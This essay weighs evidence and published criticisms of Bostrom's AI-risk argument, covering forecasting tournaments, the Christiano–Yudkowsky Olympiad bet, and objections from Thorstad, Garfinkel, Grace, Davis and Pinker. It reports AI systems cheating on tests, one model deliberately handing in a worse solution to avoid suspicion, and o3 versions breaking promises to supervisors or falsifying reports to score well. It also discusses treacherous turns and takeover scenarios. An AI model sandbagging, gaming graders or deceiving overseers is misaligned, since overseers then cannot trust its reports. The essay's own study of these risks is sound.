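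The row on programming goals is the most disputed. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, discusses whether people who had worried about specifying human values should worry less now that GPT-4 follows directions and respects moral limits fairly well. It would be odd if GPT-4's behavior counted for nothing, but how much it counts depends on when someone last updated their views. Someone who already drew the obvious conclusion from GPT-3 in 2020 has much less to take in than someone whose views date from 2014.

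It also leaves a gap, because a system can know what people value and still pursue something else. Bostrom's example was a machine whose goal was to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money, but once it is clever enough, it puts electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

That example comes from *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book that also contains his story about testing. In the story, driverless trucks crash and drones fire at civilians, and engineers learn from years of data that smarter systems have fewer accidents. A laboratory then tests a new general system in a sealed environment, where "the signs are all good", and lets it out. Bostrom argued that greater intelligence could make weak systems safer but strong ones more dangerous, and he called the moment of change the treacherous turn.

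Some of the signs have been bad. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model got hold of a test's answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The testing organisation METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. These cases are evidence against Bostrom's story, in which people got no warning, but they support the idea behind it, that a system might manage what its testers see. His book may also have helped keep his prediction from coming true, since people who had read it knew what to look for.

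### How well forecasters did

The 2022 tournament allows a cleaner test, because its participants wrote down probabilities in advance. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

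| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, in July 2025. If each group's forecast represents a theory of how fast AI is moving, the likelihood ratio is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, in favour of the experts' theory. An evaluator who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give the experts' theory a probability of about 79 per cent. But the experts also thought the result unlikely, and the likelihood ratio would favour a theory that gave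 it a 50 per cent chance over theirs by nearly six to one.

It is tempting to go on to trust the experts about extinction too, since they also gave AI a much higher chance of causing it. But the ratio of 3.7 is about speed. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6 per cent if the experts are right about speed, and at 3 per cent if the superforecasters are. Before the Olympiad the overall figure was 4.5 per cent, and afterwards it is

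0.79 × 6% + 0.21 × 3% ≈ 5.4%

That is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 for catastrophe. For someone who thinks the danger doesn't depend on speed, the ratio is 1.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the rest of the results give no reason to prefer the experts in general. Experts on climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecast for carbon capture less accurate, whereas expecting rapid change had made forecasts about AI more accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

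Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited those rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that trends would continue.

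The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about existential risks, though with only 38 questions, the institute could have missed a weak connection. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030 and includes one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

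### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disagreed in public about the same Olympiad. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, with plenty of visible growth before anything like superintelligence, while Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change. Both took the danger seriously, so a bet on whether AI was dangerous would have been no use to them.

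Yudkowsky and Christiano had great trouble finding anything else to bet on. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he didn't expect such a training run until after people had faced the main danger. He was willing to bet on very fast economic growth before the end of the world, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet only when the end was already close.

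*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records two forecasts that an AI would be capable of winning gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credibility, meaning a likelihood ratio of 2. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had put the chance of it not happening at 92 per cent and Yudkowsky at 84 per cent, a ratio of 1.1. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost.

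The most useful part is what Christiano wrote about losing before he lost. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. The second change also fixes what he should have concluded from a win. With gold at 8 per cent, an average that comes out at 30 per cent requires the probability of an abrupt takeoff to fall to about 28 per cent if no AI got gold:

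0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 28.3% ≈ 30%

He also said that a surprise in theorem proving wouldn't discredit forecasting from trends, because the field had almost no earlier trend. He added that few people had invested in the subject, so the result was little evidence of whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete.

Even one bit, which would double Yudkowsky's weight, may have been too large an update. A commenter wanted to shift by about 5 per cent instead, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, writing that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, while people really wanted to compare their whole pictures of AI. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's side "for different reasons than him", so the medal equally supported a theory that Yudkowsky may not hold. After the result, one reader admitted having "lost track of what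 the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Writing down the theories behind a bet, along with the odds, would prevent this.

### What trained models are trying to do

Mathematics contests can't show whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended, a question more central to Bostrom's argument. Much AI training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This might give a model the goal of doing what its developers intended, or the goal of getting high scores from the grader. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended.

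Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts to give them false beliefs. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another was taught the reverse. The contrast matters because a model taught only what the grader rewards may assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

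The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, on a programming task they couldn't finish without it. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, and in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, while results for conflicts between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

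Højmark and colleagues had predicted the increase, and a flat result would have counted against them. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party but did poorly with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Someone who finds Bostrom persuasive will think these numbers fit the sponsor example. Testers who graded the late version on honesty would have seen it break its promise 9 per cent of the time but learned little about the 87 per cent. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, and they warn that nothing keeps such a model's behaviour steady once no grader is present. Their method also doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

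A less worried reader can answer that these versions of o3 had received no safety training, and that the tasks were mostly short programming exercises. The late version was also very honest when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, which suggests that developers can get honesty by rewarding it. Seeking a high score is also very different from seeking to take over the world. And researchers caught the problem in a laboratory, where such problems are supposed to be caught.

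Both readings fit the data, but the experiment should still raise our confidence in the premise that training produces goals its designers didn't intend, at least before safety training. The increase should be moderate, because the evidence comes from a single training run. The experiment has almost no bearing on whether such a system could gain a decisive advantage. It does count against Quillette's sceptical claim that programs have goals only because people put them there, and that "What's missing is the seeking." A model that breaks a promise to score well is seeking something in the sense that matters for safety, whether or not it feels anything.

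### Where updating goes wrong

The most common mistake is to reinterpret a claim after the result is in. Bostrom did discuss machines that learn human values, so his defenders can fairly say that GPT-4's grasp of ethics doesn't contradict his book. But many of them would probably have claimed confirmation if GPT-4 had been bad at ethics. If so, its success must count at least a little against their view. Sceptics make the same mistake if they decide after each new experiment that the model's behaviour wasn't real seeking.

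Another mistake is to count one surprise several times. Multiplying the four ratios from the tournament gives about 65, which would take an evaluator from even odds to more than 98 per cent confidence in the experts' theory. But multiplying requires the four results to be independent given each theory, and they aren't, because all four depended largely on language models improving faster than people expected. The proper ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65. Several rows of the scorecard overlap in the same way, so adding up its marks would be meaningless.

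People also treat success on one premise as evidence for the others. If recent progress raised Carlsmith's first premise, on timelines, from 65 per cent to certainty and changed nothing else, his overall figure would rise only from about 5 per cent to 0.05/0.65, or about 8 per cent. Faster progress might also make some of the later premises more probable, for instance by leaving people less time to prepare, but that needs a separate argument.

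## Weighing the criticisms that have been published

Critics have disputed almost every premise of Bostrom's argument and several of those behind strong longtermism. An evaluator needs to know how much of the conclusion still holds after weighing each objection against the best reply to it. The number of objections is very little help with this, because some sound objections target premises the argument doesn't need and some clumsy ones identify a real flaw.

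### Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is probably the most careful attack on a single premise. It disputes the hypothesis that machines able to improve themselves will do so at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. Bostrom relies on something like this when he claims that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. Thorstad argues that such a striking hypothesis needs strong evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect progress to slow instead.

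Good ideas get harder to find. Economists estimate that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If a tenth of the work of improving AI consists of waiting for factories or slow experiments, then doing the rest instantly makes the whole process only ten times faster. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in computers' performance, for example in chess ratings.

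Bostrom's growth equation shows how much depends on the size of these effects. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, supplies all the effort that goes into improving it, and at first gains one unit a year. The equation then gives the time it needs to reach 1,000:

| Difficulty of improving the system | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 7 years |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 61 years |
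| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 999 years |

Thorstad's evidence makes the top row hard to believe, but it doesn't show which of the other rows is closer to the truth. The starting pace also matters, since a system that at first gained one unit a day would get through even the bottom row in under three years.

Defenders can also use the chip figures to support their case. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the density of chips doubled roughly 20 times, so each doubling of research effort went with nearly five doublings of density. If better chips let a company run proportionately more AI researchers, the supply of researchers would grow faster than the difficulty of the work. This is a good answer to the point about ideas but a much weaker one to the point about bottlenecks, because a company can't copy a chip factory in seconds, as it can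 a software researcher.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of evidence to argue that progress doesn't stop at the human level. It points out that AI went within a year from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing a match to the best. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world. Thorstad's bottlenecks concern tasks that do involve waiting, so Go is a poor guide to them.

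His paper should make an evaluator much less confident in a jump within days or weeks, but it gives little reason to doubt a transition that takes decades.

### A long future has to be a safe one

Thorstad's other paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, bears on strong longtermism. Part of it comes down to a short calculation. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and each century that people survive has a value of *v*. The expected value of the future is then

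*V* = *v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the later risks alone. The expected value rises by exactly *f* × *v*. Cutting the risk by 1 per cent is therefore worth 1 per cent of the value of a single century, however long the universe lasts. When the risk is high, the same fractional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but preventing it gains less, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

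People who think the danger is great, and will stay great, can't also count on an enormous future. With a risk of 10 per cent per century and ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is about 90 billion. If Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions from 2021 stay the same, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves about 0.00002 lives, against 0.025 for bednets. The figure for AI safety falls from 100 lives, on their most restricted estimate, to 0.09, which is still better than bednets but not overwhelmingly so.

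The usual reply is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. This keeps the estimates large, but it is a strong extra premise. The original estimate of 10¹⁵ assumes a chance of survival that requires an average risk of about one in two million per century. Someone defending the estimate has to explain how people will become that safe. If the answer is that a friendly superintelligence will protect them, strong longtermism depends on another forecast about AI.

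### From possible goals to likely ones

Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, mainly criticized the steps between the premises. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he granted that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be disastrous, but denied that this is strong evidence about the goals people would actually give it. Similarly, there are far more ways to fly a plane with at least one window open than with every window shut, but this doesn't mean that airliners usually fly with open windows.

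He also doubted that engineers would build a very capable machine and only then discover that its goals were wrong, because they work on capability and goals together. For example, they would consider a household robot that wrecks the furniture unfinished. He thought the classic arguments made the danger look larger because they were based on a sudden jump from harmless to all-powerful, which would leave no time for ordinary corrections.

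I think Garfinkel is right that nobody can get from "most possible goals" to "probable goals" by logic alone.

The o3 experiments are evidence against his view of what training produces. OpenAI developed the model's abilities and goals together, yet training still made it more inclined to please its grader. So although his objection removes one reason to expect bad goals, newer experiments provide a modest new one.

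Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps at every stage of the argument. One is that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of machines, from a thermostat, which is slightly goal-directed, to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. The argument depends on machines close to the second extreme, but customers may prefer one in the middle, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

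Another gap is that imperfect goals may be good enough. People's own values differ, so a machine whose values differed from yours by a similar amount would be no worse than another person in charge. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving just one human value, such as boredom, off the list could ruin the future. Grace compares such an omission to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory, a mistake that systems trained on thousands of photographs hardly ever make.

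She also doubts that intelligence brings as much power as Bostrom supposed. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to knowledge that millions of others built up. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years.

Grace herself replies that AI systems can probably absorb shared knowledge and coordinate better than people do. She also points out that a system that only pretended to have its trainers' goals could actually have almost any goal, in which case the comparison with faces fails. A defender can add that a company may run a hundred thousand copies of a system, so comparing it with one von Neumann unfairly favours the sceptic.

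Her list is unusually useful because she describes how the world might look if each gap mattered. If strong goal-directedness were easy to avoid, she expected demand to be mostly for systems that turn inputs into outputs without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies now sell agents as fast as they can build them, so that expectation looks wrong. If learned goals were close enough, people would "basically get what we trained for", which is roughly true of everyday assistants but not of the o3 versions. If individual intelligence brought little power, AI systems would do impressive work that many people bought, and the money would go to the systems' owners, which is a fair description of 2026.

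### What Davis attacked

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed *Superintelligence* in October 2014. In his reading, Bostrom assumes that intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with a single value, that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power, even "virtual omnipotence", and that ethics is much harder for a computer than intelligence.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that these claims are all stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom wrote that if someone measured a machine's IQ at 6,455, "We would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do", and he offered his equations only as illustrations. But *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, by another sympathetic reader, finds no significant misrepresentation and agrees that Bostrom should have considered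 models in which intelligence has several dimensions.

Both replies have a point. Bostrom didn't assert that intelligence is one number, but a quick jump is easier to argue for if it is. MIRI repairs the argument by dropping the word "intelligence" and arguing instead that a system that programs better than people writes a still better programmer, and that other reasoning abilities improve along with programming. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the abilities do improve together. The repair also makes Thorstad's complaint about weak evidence harder to answer, because the equations, if they are only illustrations, are no evidence that growth will be fast.

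On power, Davis observed that elephants have bigger brains than mice but do not rule them, and that running a mind faster only saves time. MIRI answers that saving time could be decisive, since a scientist who thought a million times faster would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI accepts that a discovery requiring a new particle accelerator would still have to wait for one to be built, so this dispute is also about bottlenecks.

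Davis thought a machine that could manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and he couldn't see why it would then be hard to make it behave morally. He was largely right about understanding, judging by the language models built since. MIRI replied that a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them, and that reply still holds.

It is better to restate the review's objections to fit the book's wording, and then see how much of them remains, than to dismiss the review over phrases like "virtual omnipotence". In this case, much of the objection about power remains, but less of the one about ethics.

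### Three popular objections

Newspapers and social media carry different criticisms from the ones in philosophy journals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns three of the popular criticisms into numbered premises and tests each premise.

The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Proponents say such talk feeds hype, gives technology executives too much influence, and shifts the focus of companies and politicians to the future. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs but find these claims largely unsupported. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

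A cruder version is that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that unaffiliated experts are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. In any case, neither version could refute Bostrom, because a true claim can still distract people or make someone money.

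According to the argument from human frailty, AI can destroy humanity only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. We already have reasons to guard against those failings, so there is little need to study machine takeovers as well. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human error would reduce many serious risks, but the conclusion doesn't convince them. Finding out which errors matter most may require studying takeovers. And if every possible accident counts as a human failing, the first premise is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

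The third argument says that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it could stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker put it most briefly, writing of an all-powerful doomsday computer: "don't build one." Others point out that people could refuse to automate the whole economy, keep AI away from weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after superintelligence, since it could hack its way to resources and make copies of itself. They find stopping beforehand more promising, but doubt that people would recognise the moment or cooperate. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works there.)

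They judge the later checkpoints too quickly. They infer from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence that a superintelligent system would get past any obstacle. A critic who doubts that intelligence brings that much power will not accept the inference. There may also be a long period when systems are dangerous but people can still switch them off.

The paper also covers objections selected for their popularity. It cites Thorstad only for a blog post about distraction and leaves out his work on growth. Its conclusion that the three arguments fall short is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about criticism in general.

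### Pinker against Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward clever retorts, but repeated that most such scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

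Some of Pinker's objections predate the exchange, including two quoted in *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* (ArtsJournal). *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, records the dispute about electricity and chips. The table sets the main objections beside the best available answers, not all of which come from Alexander.

| Pinker's objection | Answer | What the answer leaves open |
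|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a set of mechanisms for particular problems, and isn't a quantity of power | Alexander: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and later models will overtake people | Whether the abilities needed to seize power improve with the rest |
| Knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment | MIRI, to Davis: thinking much faster would still save a great deal of time | How often a takeover would have to wait for experiments |
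| A machine that cared only about paperclips would be stupid, and nobody would give it power | Häggström: it could understand other goals without sharing them | Whether its makers would notice in time |
| Intelligence doesn't imply a will to power | Bostrom: power is a useful means to almost any goal | How consistently trained systems pursue goals |
| AI depends on chips and electricity that people provide | Alexander: people will hand over the power themselves | Whether they could take it back |

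Alexander answered the first objection directly. In a 2022 discussion, critics noted that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, but Pinker doubted they would. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Alexander adds that abilities tend to rise together, in rats and primates as well as in successive AI models. This is strong evidence against Pinker's forecasts. It doesn't address his point about experiments, since mathematicians can solve such problems without them.

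The objection about a will to power does not address instrumental convergence, but it was still among the questions in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a November interview with Pinker.

His November essay is more precise. An abridged Chinese version, 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), lists six things that would all have to happen: someone builds a vastly superhuman AI; it acquires the goal or subgoal of killing everyone; it hides this and escapes control; it obtains the means to kill more than eight billion people; it overcomes all resistance; and its plan works in an unpredictable world. For the combined probability to reach 30 per cent, each step would need a probability of about 82 per cent (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30).

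The arithmetic is right, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who says 30 per cent. But each probability has to assume that the earlier links hold, and an AI able to invent such weapons and escape unnoticed would find the later steps easier. The last two links also overlap, since a plan that has overcome all resistance has mostly worked already. Even if every link had a probability of only 50 per cent, the product would be 1.6 per cent, which is far too high to call preposterous. Carlsmith gave his six premises an average probability of about 61 per cent and arrived at 5 per cent overall. Pinker's chain also covers only extinction, whereas Bostrom's conclusion includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

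### Repairs that predict something

Arguments often survive a successful objection because their defenders change them. After critics attacked Bostrom's scenario of a sudden jump in AI capability, many people who worried about AI turned to scenarios in which humans lose control gradually. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano described people handing more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, until nobody can correct the systems. When Grace outlined the basic case for AI risk in 2022, she allowed for both a rapid takeover and a slow accumulation of power.

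*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) helps explain why such repairs are easy to make. It separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. A critic can refute "within a few years" without refuting the claim about direction.

Critics may suspect defenders of cheating when they change their premises but keep their conclusion. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought it depended on the change. He argued that scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, often rightly. He called a series of revisions progressive if each one predicts something new and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions only explain away existing results.

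When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, for example, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there. Mercury also strayed, and he later proposed another unseen planet to explain it. This proposal looked just as good as the first until astronomers searched for the planet and never found it. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

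The move from sudden to gradual takeover is arguably progressive, because it makes new predictions. The sudden version allowed for almost no warning, whereas the gradual one implies that weaker systems will misbehave visibly and that people will use them anyway. METR's finding that a public model cheated frequently supports this change only moderately, because people who think AI is safe in the long run also expect some faults. But treating every well-behaved system as a possible pretender predicts nothing new, and this habit is what invites the charge of unfalsifiability.

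Sceptics make both kinds of revision too. Someone who decides after each advance that the newly solved task never required real intelligence is only protecting a conclusion. Grace did the opposite when she described worlds that people could compare with the real one. Pinker has improved in this respect. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quoted him complaining in general terms about chains of "one dubious assumption after another". By 2026 he had named the assumptions, so his opponents can say which of them they dispute.

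Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating theory, since a losing side may recover. His distinction therefore helps an evaluator decide how much credit a repair deserves today, but not when to give up on either argument.

### How to grade a criticism

A criticism is as strong as the fall in the conclusion's probability once its defenders have made their best repair. To work this out, the evaluator has to include every route to the conclusion from the start. Suppose someone thinks a sudden and a gradual transition equally likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent if it is sudden and 10 per cent if it is gradual. The total is

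0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Thorstad then persuades this person that a sudden transition has only a 10 per cent chance:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

The criticism roughly halved the estimated risk, although it nearly eliminated the premise it disputed. If the person is only half convinced, the estimate should fall about half as far, to 19 per cent.

A defender who repairs an argument after a criticism has to give the repaired version the probability it deserved before the criticism appeared. A defender who has just lost the argument about sudden transitions needs new evidence to raise the danger of gradual ones from 10 to 25 per cent. The evaluator should be as generous to critics as to defenders, and so should grade the best version of an objection even if the critic put it badly, as Davis sometimes did.

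Now suppose a different critic leaves the speed of the transition alone and gives good reasons to think that training produces harmful goals half as often as this person believed. That halves the danger on both routes:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

Moderate doubt that the goals would be harmful lowers the total slightly more than almost completely refuting the sudden jump does, because the gradual version of the argument also depends on harmful goals.

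## What it shows when no strong refutation has appeared

Published criticisms have weakened parts of both arguments, but none has convinced most informed people that either argument fails. Defenders often count this in their favour, reasoning that someone would have found a fatal flaw by now if there were one. Sceptics argue similarly that if the arguments were good, more leading experts would have accepted them by now. Holden Karnofsky has relied on both kinds of reasoning at different times, and he has explained in unusual detail why he changed his mind.

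### Karnofsky's change of mind

In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, Karnofsky first heard that AI might be dangerous. He heard it from people who later joined the effective altruism community, and who introduced him to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he recalls that he found the subject fascinating and could follow the basic logic, but felt unqualified to judge it. He gave the most weight to MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements from people who seemed to have relevant expertise. He assumed that such an important topic must have experts somewhere, and that they had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them.

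By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew what the unstated counterargument was. MIRI pictured a future AI as an "agent" that acts to achieve a goal. He thought engineers might well build "tools" instead, which work out an answer and leave a person to decide what to do with it. None of the MIRI supporters he asked could give a good reason to expect agents, and friends in technical jobs often found the tool idea intuitive. He also doubted MIRI's judgement, because its staff seemed to think they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

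In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject or afraid that talking about it would make them look unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it got a good deal of praise. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and reports from it persuaded him that he had been wrong to think there were hidden counterarguments. He concluded that most experts had never engaged with the subject, because it didn't belong to any field.

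Each of his observations supports this conclusion only if it was more likely when experts hadn't engaged than when they had strong objections but kept them private.

| What Karnofsky observed | Why it supports his conclusion | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Friends in AI said many of the book's points were new to their colleagues | People can't have a considered reply to a point they have never heard | The friends may have had unusual colleagues |
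| AI researchers showed little interest and gave few concrete reasons | Someone with a strong objection could have mentioned it | They may have sensed that nobody could build such a machine, without having put the reasons into words |
| The book got praise, including from public figures | He had expected it to sink | Public figures aren't experts on AI |
| Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real | An expert had looked and had no rebuttal | Among thousands of researchers, at least one was likely to agree anyway |
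| The published criticisms didn't seem compelling to him | A famous book should have drawn out any strong objections | The best critics may have been busy, and he had earlier felt unqualified to judge |
| No AI researcher he came across used the tool objection | That objection probably didn't explain their silence | They may have had a different one |
| Reports from the conference mentioned no strong counterargument | Experts had a good chance to state one | People who think a subject is silly seldom fly to a conference about it |

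The first row is the best evidence, and the praise from public figures is worth almost nothing. Several rows depend on what the same few friends told him. He was probably right that most experts hadn't engaged. Field's later survey, which found that many machine learning researchers barely knew the key terms, is consistent with this.

Karnofsky admits to other influences. Learning about reinforcement learning convinced him that agents might be easier to build than tools. That now looks right, since companies sell agents. He had also grown to like and respect the effective altruism community, and one of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute. He thought his changing social circle was a minor factor, but an outsider can't check that.

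Karnofsky stopped believing in hidden counterarguments within about a year of the book's publication, and some of the best criticisms, including Garfinkel's and Grace's, took six to eight years to appear. This doesn't show that he gave up too early, because his guess had been about objections that experts already held in 2012 and could have explained over lunch. If good objections took years to work out, that suggests few people had been working on them, and it means the lack of a strong refutation in early 2015 was hardly any evidence that Bostrom was right.

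Learning that experts never considered an argument should only cancel an earlier update made because they hadn't endorsed it. Suppose someone gives Bostrom's argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound, which is odds of 1 to 4. This person then hears that experts haven't endorsed it, and judges this four times as likely if the argument is unsound as if it is sound. The odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. If the person then learns that the experts hadn't considered the argument at all, the estimate should return to 20 per cent, and rise above that only for some other reason.

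### When "I would have heard by now" is a good reason

People are often right to infer things from silence. Someone who has read the news this morning, for example, can be confident that nobody assassinated the president last night. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied beliefs like this, where a person rejects a claim because they would have heard about it if it were true. Gerken (2012) explains in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* that, for Goldberg, such beliefs are reasonable because of the community's "coverage reliability", which is how reliably it would find and report something if it were true.

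Goldberg sets five conditions, which Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list by name. Applied to the claim that Bostrom's argument has a fatal flaw, they come to this:

1. Some community investigates such matters and reports what it finds. Several communities investigate parts of the argument, but none is responsible for all of it.
2. That community would reliably find the flaw and report it. This is doubtful, especially for a flaw that lies between two fields, such as a word that changes meaning.
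3. Enough time has passed. Critics have had twelve years, which is a lot better than the few months they'd had in early 2015.
4. The community has been silent. It hasn't been, since critics have published dozens of objections. Only a decisive one is missing, and people disagree about what would count as decisive.
5. The evaluator would have come across a report if there were one. Someone who reads only authors who fear AI, or only authors who laugh at them, may not meet this condition.

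Karnofsky's reasoning in 2012 failed on the first two. He assumed that some community of experts covered the dangers of advanced AI, but he couldn't find one when he looked.

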